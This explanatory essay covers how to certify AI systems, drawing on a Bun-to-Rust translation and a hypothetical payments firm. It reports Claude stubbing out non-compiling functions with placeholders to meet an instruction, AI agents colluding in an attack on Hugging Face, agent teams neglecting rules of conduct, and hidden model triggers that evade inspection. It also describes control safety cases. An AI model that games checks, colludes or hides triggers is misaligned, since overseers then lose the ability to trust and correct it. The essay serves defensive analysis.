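A recent software project combined speed with the use of many copies. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner was the only supervising engineer and used about 50 automated workflows, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times. The translation passed all of Bun's existing tests after 11 days.

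Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. This is a guess, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But the translation is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of the new source files inside Anthropic's coding program.

The job suited many copies unusually well because it was split into 1,448 files and the tests could check the result automatically. When the first full draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the copies divided the errors among themselves.

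The new code follows the old so closely that, according to Sumner, anyone who understands one understands the other. A reader who saw only one file might well take it for the work of a careful engineer, but not one who saw the whole translation. It added just over a million lines, and reading them at one line per second without stopping would take 280 hours, which is longer than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he also relied on other copies of Claude to review it, and checked that they were catching mistakes. He reports 19 known cases in which the translation broke something that had worked, all since fixed.

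This shows that one person can start and direct more work than they could ever read. It doesn't prove that 64 systems with only human ability could do the same work, because the model may also be better than most engineers at parts of it.

### When copies fail together

When Sumner told Claude to get all the code to compile, it began replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with placeholders. A team of engineers probably wouldn't all have misread the instruction this way, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake given the same instruction.

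Suppose a bank has 10,000 clerks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of making a serious error on any given day. The bank replaces them with 10,000 copies of an AI clerk. Each copy has the same chance of error, but only because of a single trigger that appears once in a million days and makes every copy fail at once.

| On a given day | 10,000 clerks who fail independently | 10,000 copies with one shared trigger |
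|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 3 in 10^27 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10^60,000 | 1 in a million |

The two columns have the same average number of failures, so a test that only counts failures can't distinguish them on average. Which one is better depends on what the bank can survive. If a single failure would ruin the bank, the copies are safer, for the same reason that copying one randomly chosen person was safer than drawing a new clerk for every action. But if the bank can survive a few errors a year and would collapse if every clerk failed on the same morning, it should prefer the people.

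A shared trigger also weakens a second signature. If two independent clerks each have a one-in-a-million chance of approving a forgery, both will approve it one time in a trillion. Two copies with the same blind spot will both approve it one time in a million, so the second signature adds no protection. A fraudster who discovers the trigger can exploit it deliberately by sending the same invoice to all 10,000 copies.

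Economists and computer scientists study this problem as algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judges would. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. That claim is too strong for a system that chooses its actions partly at random or whose copies see different invoices.

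People don't fail independently either. Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can seem to agree too much because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two clerks each judge 95% of easy invoices correctly and 55% of hard ones, and half of all invoices are hard. Each clerk is right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent across all invoices, they would agree, whether rightly or wrongly, 62.5% of the time. They would actually agree 70.5% of the time, even if neither influenced the other. The assessor should therefore compare the copies with real groups of clerks, who attended the same training and face the same wave of forgeries, and not with the left-hand column of the table.

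Copies can, however, be corrected faster than people. When Sumner saw the placeholders, he changed one instruction, and within a few hours the copies stopped producing them. Retraining 10,000 people takes much longer. The firm benefits from this speed only if it notices the error before the copies have done irreversible damage.

### Choosing the unit

A limit on the risk per action does not limit the number of actions. If the payments firm's AI clerk takes a million actions a day and causes one disaster per billion actions, the firm expects a disaster every 1,000 days. If the firm starts nine more copies at the same speed, it expects one every 100 days, even though each copy stays within the limit. The assessor therefore has to decide how much activity to count as one unit when certifying the system.

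| Unit | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An action | One payment or email | A theft split into many payments |
| A task | One invoice from arrival to payment, with all discarded drafts | Faults that build up across invoices |
| A copy | Everything one running AI clerk does in a stated period | Copies that fail together or combine their work |
| A deployment | All the firm's copies and the programs that choose between their proposals | The same model failing at other firms |

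Certifying each copy wouldn't be enough even if the copies had no shared trigger. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the developers' rules of conduct less closely. Agents that saw only a narrow part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Shen and colleagues didn't compare the AI teams with teams of people, who may have the same weakness.

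At the payments firm, one copy might update a supplier's bank details from a forged letter, another might approve the invoice because the details match, and a third might release the money. Each does what a clerk would do with the information it has. Copies can also cooperate on purpose. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they pursued goals none of them could have achieved alone.

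The firm therefore needs a certificate for the whole deployment, because its owners care whether the firm survives, whichever copy is at fault. The human side of the bound is then the behaviour of a whole accounts department, including its managers and auditors. Evidence about departments is much scarcer, since a year of one department's work is a single observation. By the rule of three, showing that such departments ruin their firms less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 department-years without a ruined firm.

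Running copies side by side doesn't necessarily make up for this. In one day, 3,000 copies could complete the three billion clean trials that would take one AI clerk 3,000 days. But if the copies share a trigger that depends on the date or a software update, running them all on the same day tests that trigger only once.

### Limits on rate, number and coordination

Since tests can't cover every way of running the system, the certificate has to state how the firm will run it. A useful rate limit caps the damage the whole deployment can do between one human check and the next. Suppose the firm could survive a loss of $500,000. If each copy could send up to $1,000 a day to new accounts, 10,000 copies could send $10 million a day. The bank would have to cap the total sent to new accounts by all copies at $500,000 until a person had looked at the accounts.

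A limit on number should count every running copy, including any started by other copies, and every draft produced for each decision. Otherwise a firm certified for one AI clerk could let that clerk run 1,000 assistants. To reduce failures shared across copies, the firm could install each update on a few copies first or give part of the work to a different model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so using more than one model need not reduce accuracy.

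To limit coordination between copies, the certificate would have to name the channels through which they can exchange information and forbid one copy from giving the second signature on another's payment. These limits work only if they are enforced, so the bank or another system outside the copies' control should apply them.

These limits also reduce the benefit of using AI. A single AI clerk held to 200 payments a day, with one draft per decision, does little that a human hire couldn't. If the firm runs 5,000 copies, it is back to a million payments a day, even though each copy works at a human pace.

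### Organisations as a precedent

A defender of human-bounded AI could reply that companies and governments also do things no individual can, and that people have long experience governing them. AISafety.info points out that corporations can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, as long as the work can be divided into pieces that one person can do. Nobody concludes from this that employees' human limits offer no protection.

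The reply is right that size alone doesn't make a group uncontrollable. Auditing and insuring an accounts department of 5,000 people is ordinary. The unit held responsible can also be larger than a person, since a company can be liable for what its employees do together.

The comparison with organisations is weaker for speed. AISafety.info notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. *Superintelligence 5* observes that organisations tend to be slow compared with their members. An employee can react at once when someone steals chewing gum, but the company took months or years to work out the procedure the employee follows. This slowness gives auditors and courts time to react, whereas a deployment of AI clerks could change its procedures in an afternoon.

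Humanlikeness is even weaker evidence of human limits when a system is copied. A fraud that needs 5,000 clerks can fail if any one of them refuses. Copies of one system can share the same goals and memories, so asking 5,000 of them is closer to asking one clerk 5,000 times. This is an advantage if that clerk is honest, but the firm can't count the copies as 5,000 independent checks against fraud.

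Companies also grow slowly. Hiring and training another 5,000 clerks takes months, which gives auditors time to expand their own staff. A firm with enough computing power could start 5,000 more copies of an AI system within minutes. If the assessor wants to rely on what people have learned from governing organisations, the certificate has to limit the deployment to a pace of work and growth that its human auditors can follow.

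## Adding evidence about how the system is built

A limit on pace holds whatever the AI clerk tries to do. Behavioural tests can't establish such a limit for the payments firm, because a system with a clean record could still cause a rare disaster, and a better attempt to get attack code out of the model could succeed where an earlier one failed. An assessor who knows how the system is built might do better, either by showing that its parts can't do certain things or by identifying a barrier that would prevent those things.

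### Good at chess for the same reasons

Conjecture's proposal, cognitive emulation, relies on how the system is built. Conjecture wants an AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A grandmaster recognises familiar patterns and looks some moves ahead, while a chess program may examine millions of positions a second. The two might play the same moves in every game an assessor watches, so the assessor would need to know how each player chooses its moves to say where its ability ends.

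Suppose two AI clerks get the same score on a test of catching forged invoices. One compares the bank details with last month's, and the other uses statistical traces in the wording that no person could see. The assessor can work out that the first clerk will hold the payment if a genuine supplier changes banks, but has to test the second to find out what it will do.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. It wants to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it is. The system's parts needn't resemble a brain. Each can be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it does what the corresponding step of human thought would do and nothing unexplained happens in the background. This approach differs from copying a particular person's brain into a computer,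 where we would trust the copy because we trusted the copying process, even if nobody understood how the copy worked.

If developers understood every part this well, they could predict what the whole system was able to do and notice before it left the human range, which would amount to a capability bound. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that, in practice, the company would use small models trained for specific tasks, inside workflows that a person can read and edit. It would avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents, and training that shapes a system's whole way of acting at once. Conjecture said it knew of no other AI architecture that bounded a system's capabilities.

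### What the critics asked

The proposal gave almost no technical detail, which Conjecture said it was withholding because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. One commenter on Conjecture's post called it a list of desiderata rather than a research agenda. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, a March 2023 forum post by three readers, asked for one example of an experiment that would belong to the programme. A reply promised a follow-up within a couple of weeks, and a reader later asked whether it was still planned.

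The three readers also asked how understanding a system's present abilities would reveal its future ones. Someone who fully understood the brain of a two-year-old could say what the child can do today, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at 30. The same problem arises for an AI clerk that keeps learning on the job. The simplest solution is to stop it from learning after certification, but then it can't learn to recognize new kinds of forgery.

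Other critics doubted that people are a good model. Wei Dai, who writes often about AI safety, disputed that we know how to build safe institutions out of people, arguing that we can't even build a company whose leaders reliably behave well. Another commenter replied that institutions have at least improved since Victorian times, since food companies no longer knowingly poison their customers. Conjecture had claimed only that people are familiar, not that they are reliably good. That is a fair answer for the payments firm, which only needs to know its clerks' failings well enough to design controls around them.

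A third objection is harder to answer. Conjecture wants its systems to be as safe as people "for the same reasons", and a commenter pointed out that this requires knowing those reasons. The proposal seems inconsistent here. Conjecture writes that developers can largely leave out emotions, values and desires when they build humanlike reasoning, but also writes, in another footnote, that our laws and institutions assume the people they govern have emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits. For example, fear of prison helps keep a clerk from emptying the account. If an AI clerk reasoned like her but had nothing to fear, it would fit into the firm's workflow, but the firm would lose that safeguard.

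*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal*, from April 2023, argues on the related topic of interchangeability that societies depend on human limitations nobody wrote down, such as the time people need to organise. Governments can often suppress a protest because it starts small and grows slowly. Systems that coordinated in seconds would change that, even if each of them reasoned like a person. The post nonetheless suggests that cognitive emulation may have milder effects than other kinds of advanced AI.

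Conjecture accepted that its design wouldn't prevent misuse. A well-understood AI clerk does what its user wants, even if that user is a dishonest manager.

### What Conjecture published next

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes the company's plans more fully. Cognitive emulation is the last of five phases. The first four are a platform for deploying AI programs, a programming language designed around language models, a way to combine many small programs, and a controlled way to teach a model new things.

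Their model for combining programs is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft only by writing short programs for tasks such as making a chest. Later programs can reuse earlier ones. A person can read each program before it runs, watch it run, or study the record afterwards. At the payments firm, a language model might write a routine for handling credit notes, and an accountant would approve it before the AI clerk used it.

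This limits what the system can do, as long as it acts only through the approved programs, but it doesn't limit what the language model knows. Readable programs can also accumulate faster than anyone can organize them. Leahy and Alfour point out that Voyager began with sensible routines and ended up with ones for catching exactly five fish.

The most interesting idea for bounding capability is the Empty Language Model. Developers would train a model on patterns of language and reasoning without facts, then add the facts it needs one at a time, checking after each addition what it had learned. If this worked, an AI clerk would know about invoices but nothing about breaking into networks, and an intruder couldn't extract knowledge the model had never been given. An assessor could then rely on what the model had been taught instead of on how hard testers had tried to find its capabilities.

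But nobody knows whether patterns and facts separate so cleanly. A model that reasons well and can read might work out an attack, or learn one from a manual the intruder supplies. Leahy and Alfour said a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for them to build, and worked instead on predicting what existing models learn from small amounts of extra training. They reported significant progress but called the research highly speculative. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end.

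### Looking inside existing models

The firm's AI clerk is a large language model that has already been trained, so the assessor would have to understand it by studying the finished model. Leahy and Alfour thought it hopeless to reverse-engineer everything such a model contains. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers, has made real progress on a smaller goal.

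In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps one of the company's models took to answer particular prompts. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also worked partly on a simplified replacement model, which doesn't always compute things the same way as the original.

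An assessor could use such methods to find out that the AI clerk compares bank details on a given invoice, which is useful evidence that a score can't provide. But a certificate needs evidence that nothing in the model will send the firm's balance away when an invoice number ends in certain digits. Tracing one invoice shows only the mechanisms that were active on that invoice, so it would miss a mechanism that only other digits trigger. Theoretical results in cryptography also show that a developer can hide some behaviours in a model so well that no practical inspection will find them.

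Inspection can still lower the risk, because finding a hidden trigger lets the firm avoid a disaster. Finding none is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the same method has found triggers that other people hid on purpose, and even then it is mainly evidence about similar triggers.

### A layer that blocks unsafe actions

A barrier between the system and the world can work even if nobody understands the system. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built one for an imitator that learns to drive from recordings of real drivers. At each moment the imitator outputs a forward and sideways acceleration. A safety layer checks whether this action is in a set of safe actions and, if it isn't, replaces it with a nearby one from the set.

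An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, however the other vehicles moved within their physical limits. The program looks for an escape among a few manoeuvres, such as an emergency brake or a swerve. It can't test every possible acceleration, so it tests a sample and uses each result to work out whether nearby accelerations are safe. Suppose a certain acceleration leaves a gap of at least 2 metres in the worst case, and changing the acceleration by one unit can shrink that gap by at most 4 metres. Every acceleration within half a unit is then safe too.

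The car also keeps an escape plan in memory. If it finds no new set of safe actions at the next step, it carries out the stored plan. So a car that starts with a safe action available always has one, and the guarantee holds for the whole drive.

Geiger and Straehle tested this on about 1,500 recorded journeys along a stretch of motorway, replacing one real driver with the imitator while the other cars moved as recorded.

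| Method | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11% to 13% |
| Imitation with a penalty for crashes during training | 11% to 22% |
| Imitation with the safety layer | 0% |

The drivers with the safety layer were less humanlike. Over four seconds, they strayed roughly 30% further from the real driver's path than the pure imitators did. Ranking these systems by humanlikeness would have placed one that crashed in more than a tenth of its runs above one that didn't crash.

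Geiger and Straehle prove that adding the layer after training can make the imitation much worse, although it takes less work. In their example, an ordinary imitator occasionally drifts toward danger and has learned how to recover. A layer added later pushes it onto the side strip, where it has no experience, and it stays there for good. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the length of the drive, but only in proportion to the length if the layer was there during training. An AI clerk could get stuck in the same way if the bank started rejecting payments and it had never learned how to respond. In the motorway tests, though, training with the layer made only a small difference.

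The guarantee has its own assumptions, including that the program has accurate information about how cars move and how hard other drivers can brake or accelerate. Geiger and Straehle removed vehicles from the simulation once they were behind the car, reasoning that a driver isn't to blame for being hit from behind, and left out journeys that began in an unsafe position. They also warn that planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious. These assumptions concern distances and brakes, so they are much easier to check than a claim about human nature.

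### A cap on payments

The payments firm can build a simpler barrier by having its bank enforce the $500,000 cap on payments to new accounts. The bank keeps a running total, S, of the money it has sent to new accounts since a person last checked the books. It releases a payment of x dollars to a new account only if:

S + x ≤ 500,000

S starts at zero after each check, and the bank releases no payment that would take it above $500,000. S therefore stays within that limit between checks whatever the AI clerk does, whether the clerk is a perfect imitator or tries to empty the account with every action.

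If the cap worked perfectly, the AI clerk's probability of sending a ruinous transfer to a new account would be zero, and it would satisfy the behavioural bound for that event with any c. Since no cap is perfect, the certificate has to state:

P(ruinous transfer) = P(attempt) · P(the cap fails, given an attempt)

If the assessor assumes the worst and sets the first factor to 1, the cap may fail at most once in a billion attempts. This calculation doesn't use a humanlikeness score. The certificate now depends on the cap, so the assessor has to examine how the cap could fail.

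- The AI clerk may have another way to send money, such as an account at a second bank.
- It may be able to mark a new account as an established one, raise the limit, or persuade someone at the bank to do so.
- Two payments may arrive at the same instant. If the bank checks both against a total of zero before recording either, it could release two payments of $300,000.
- The person who resets the total may not notice what is missing. If the AI clerk steals $400,000 between checks and three checks in a row miss it, the firm has lost $1.2 million.

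Established suppliers need a separate cap, unless the firm can count on recovering overpayments. People have to approve any genuine payment above the limit, such as the deposit on a new warehouse.

The method works because the bank can state the disaster as a condition on amounts and accounts. The bank can't do the same for the email that misleads the manager, because no running total measures how misleading an email is. A barrier can still keep the AI clerk from writing to certain people, but it can't prevent the clerk from sending a harmful email to someone it has to write to.

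### Why the model itself is harder to prove safe

The argument about S is a small example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Engineers can do this for a payment cap because the program is short and the property is exact.

They have also done it for small neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and received a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The AI clerk's model has billions of parameters and takes free text as input.

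The reasoning about neighbours that Geiger and Straehle used also becomes impractical. With two kinds of acceleration and ten intervals for each, the program checks 100 boxes. With 20 kinds of action, it would have to check 10^20. Looking further ahead also shrinks the region that each check covers, because small differences in an action can grow at every step. If a difference can grow by 10% per step, it can be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Text has no useful neighbours, since adding the word "not" or one more zero can make a harmless instruction ruinous.

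A deeper problem is that someone has to state the property mathematically before it can be proved. This is possible for "Never release more than $500,000" but not for "Never pay a forged invoice", because whether an invoice is forged depends on facts outside the computer. "Never do what no clerk would do" would require an exact model of clerks. So formal verification can now establish limits on what a large model can reach, by proving properties of the simple programs around it, but not yet on how the model will behave across everything it might read.

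### Limits on computing power and memory

Some researchers would restrict the system's resources instead. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy survey the limits of human intellect and suggest building some of them into advanced AI, including limits on computing power and memory. Hardware limits appeal to an assessor because they don't depend on the system's goals.

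The human limit on computation is uncertain, however. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers estimates from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each token, so it could write 50 tokens a second within even the lowest of these limits and half a million within the highest. The elite debaters in the persuasion experiments wrote about one word every two seconds.

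A system with human-level computing power can be far faster than a person at some tasks and worse at others. A pocket calculator, for example, has almost no computing power but beats everyone at long division. If the firm wants to limit speed, it should limit the number of messages and payments directly.

Memory limits have a similar weakness. A thousand-page manual on breaking into networks takes up only a few megabytes as text, so any memory large enough for the AI clerk's job has room for it. The firm needs to control which facts go in, which was the Empty Language Model's purpose. A memory limit would also have to cover every file the system can write and every computer it can rent. Still, a limit on total computing power can restrict how many copies run at once, which would help the firm enforce its deployment limits.

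### Safety cases

The assessor now has several kinds of evidence and needs a way to combine them. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each.

The main claim for the payments firm is that a ruinous transfer will happen at most once in a billion actions. With the cap in place, its safety case might look like this:

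| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the cap | The bank's contract, a list of the firm's accounts, and attempts by hired testers to find another route |
| The cap never releases more than the limit | A proof about the program, and tests with simultaneous payments |
| Nobody the AI clerk can reach is able to raise the limit | The bank's access records, and trials in which testers try to talk its staff into it |
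| People notice losses before resetting the total | Drills with planted forgeries |

The main claim allows one disaster every 1,000 days. If the assessor divides this allowance equally among the four supporting claims, each may fail ruinously only once in 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The AI clerk is new, so it has no record that long, but the bank may have one for the cap. If 1,000 customers had used the same cap for ten years without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 1.2 million customer-days, which is 300 times lower than the allowed rate. The assessor should count on a much smaller margin, because those customers weren't probing the cap a million times a day.

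A humanlikeness score could support some of the smaller claims. The people who check the books have learned to recognise human mistakes, and their experience is more likely to carry over if the AI clerk makes similar ones. The drills would test this directly. The score could also help the firm estimate how many blocked payments its staff will have to review each day. If the estimate is wrong, they will notice within the week, and the error won't cause serious harm. A sudden drop in the score after an update would be a good reason to repeat the other tests. Average-case closeness is enough for all of these uses, but a good score can't replace any row of the table.

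AI developers have begun to use safety cases. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a company's internal AI agent that might try to leak secret information. A team of testers trains or instructs a model to leak as much as it can while the company's safeguards are running. The safety argument then depends on whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards will work as well in real use, and whether the company extrapolated cautiously from the tests. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is well behaved, so it needs no evidence that the agent resembles a person.

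In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that it would extend this to some large internal deployments. The new UN regulation on automated driving also requires manufacturers to provide a safety case. Likeness to people is not sufficient under either of these. Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer has to argue from evidence that its vehicle is at least as good as a competent human driver.

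A safety case can also follow the right format and still make a bad argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. An assessor who has watched an AI clerk behave like a trusted colleague for months could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to pay a separate team to try to refute the argument, starting with the claim everyone finds most obvious.
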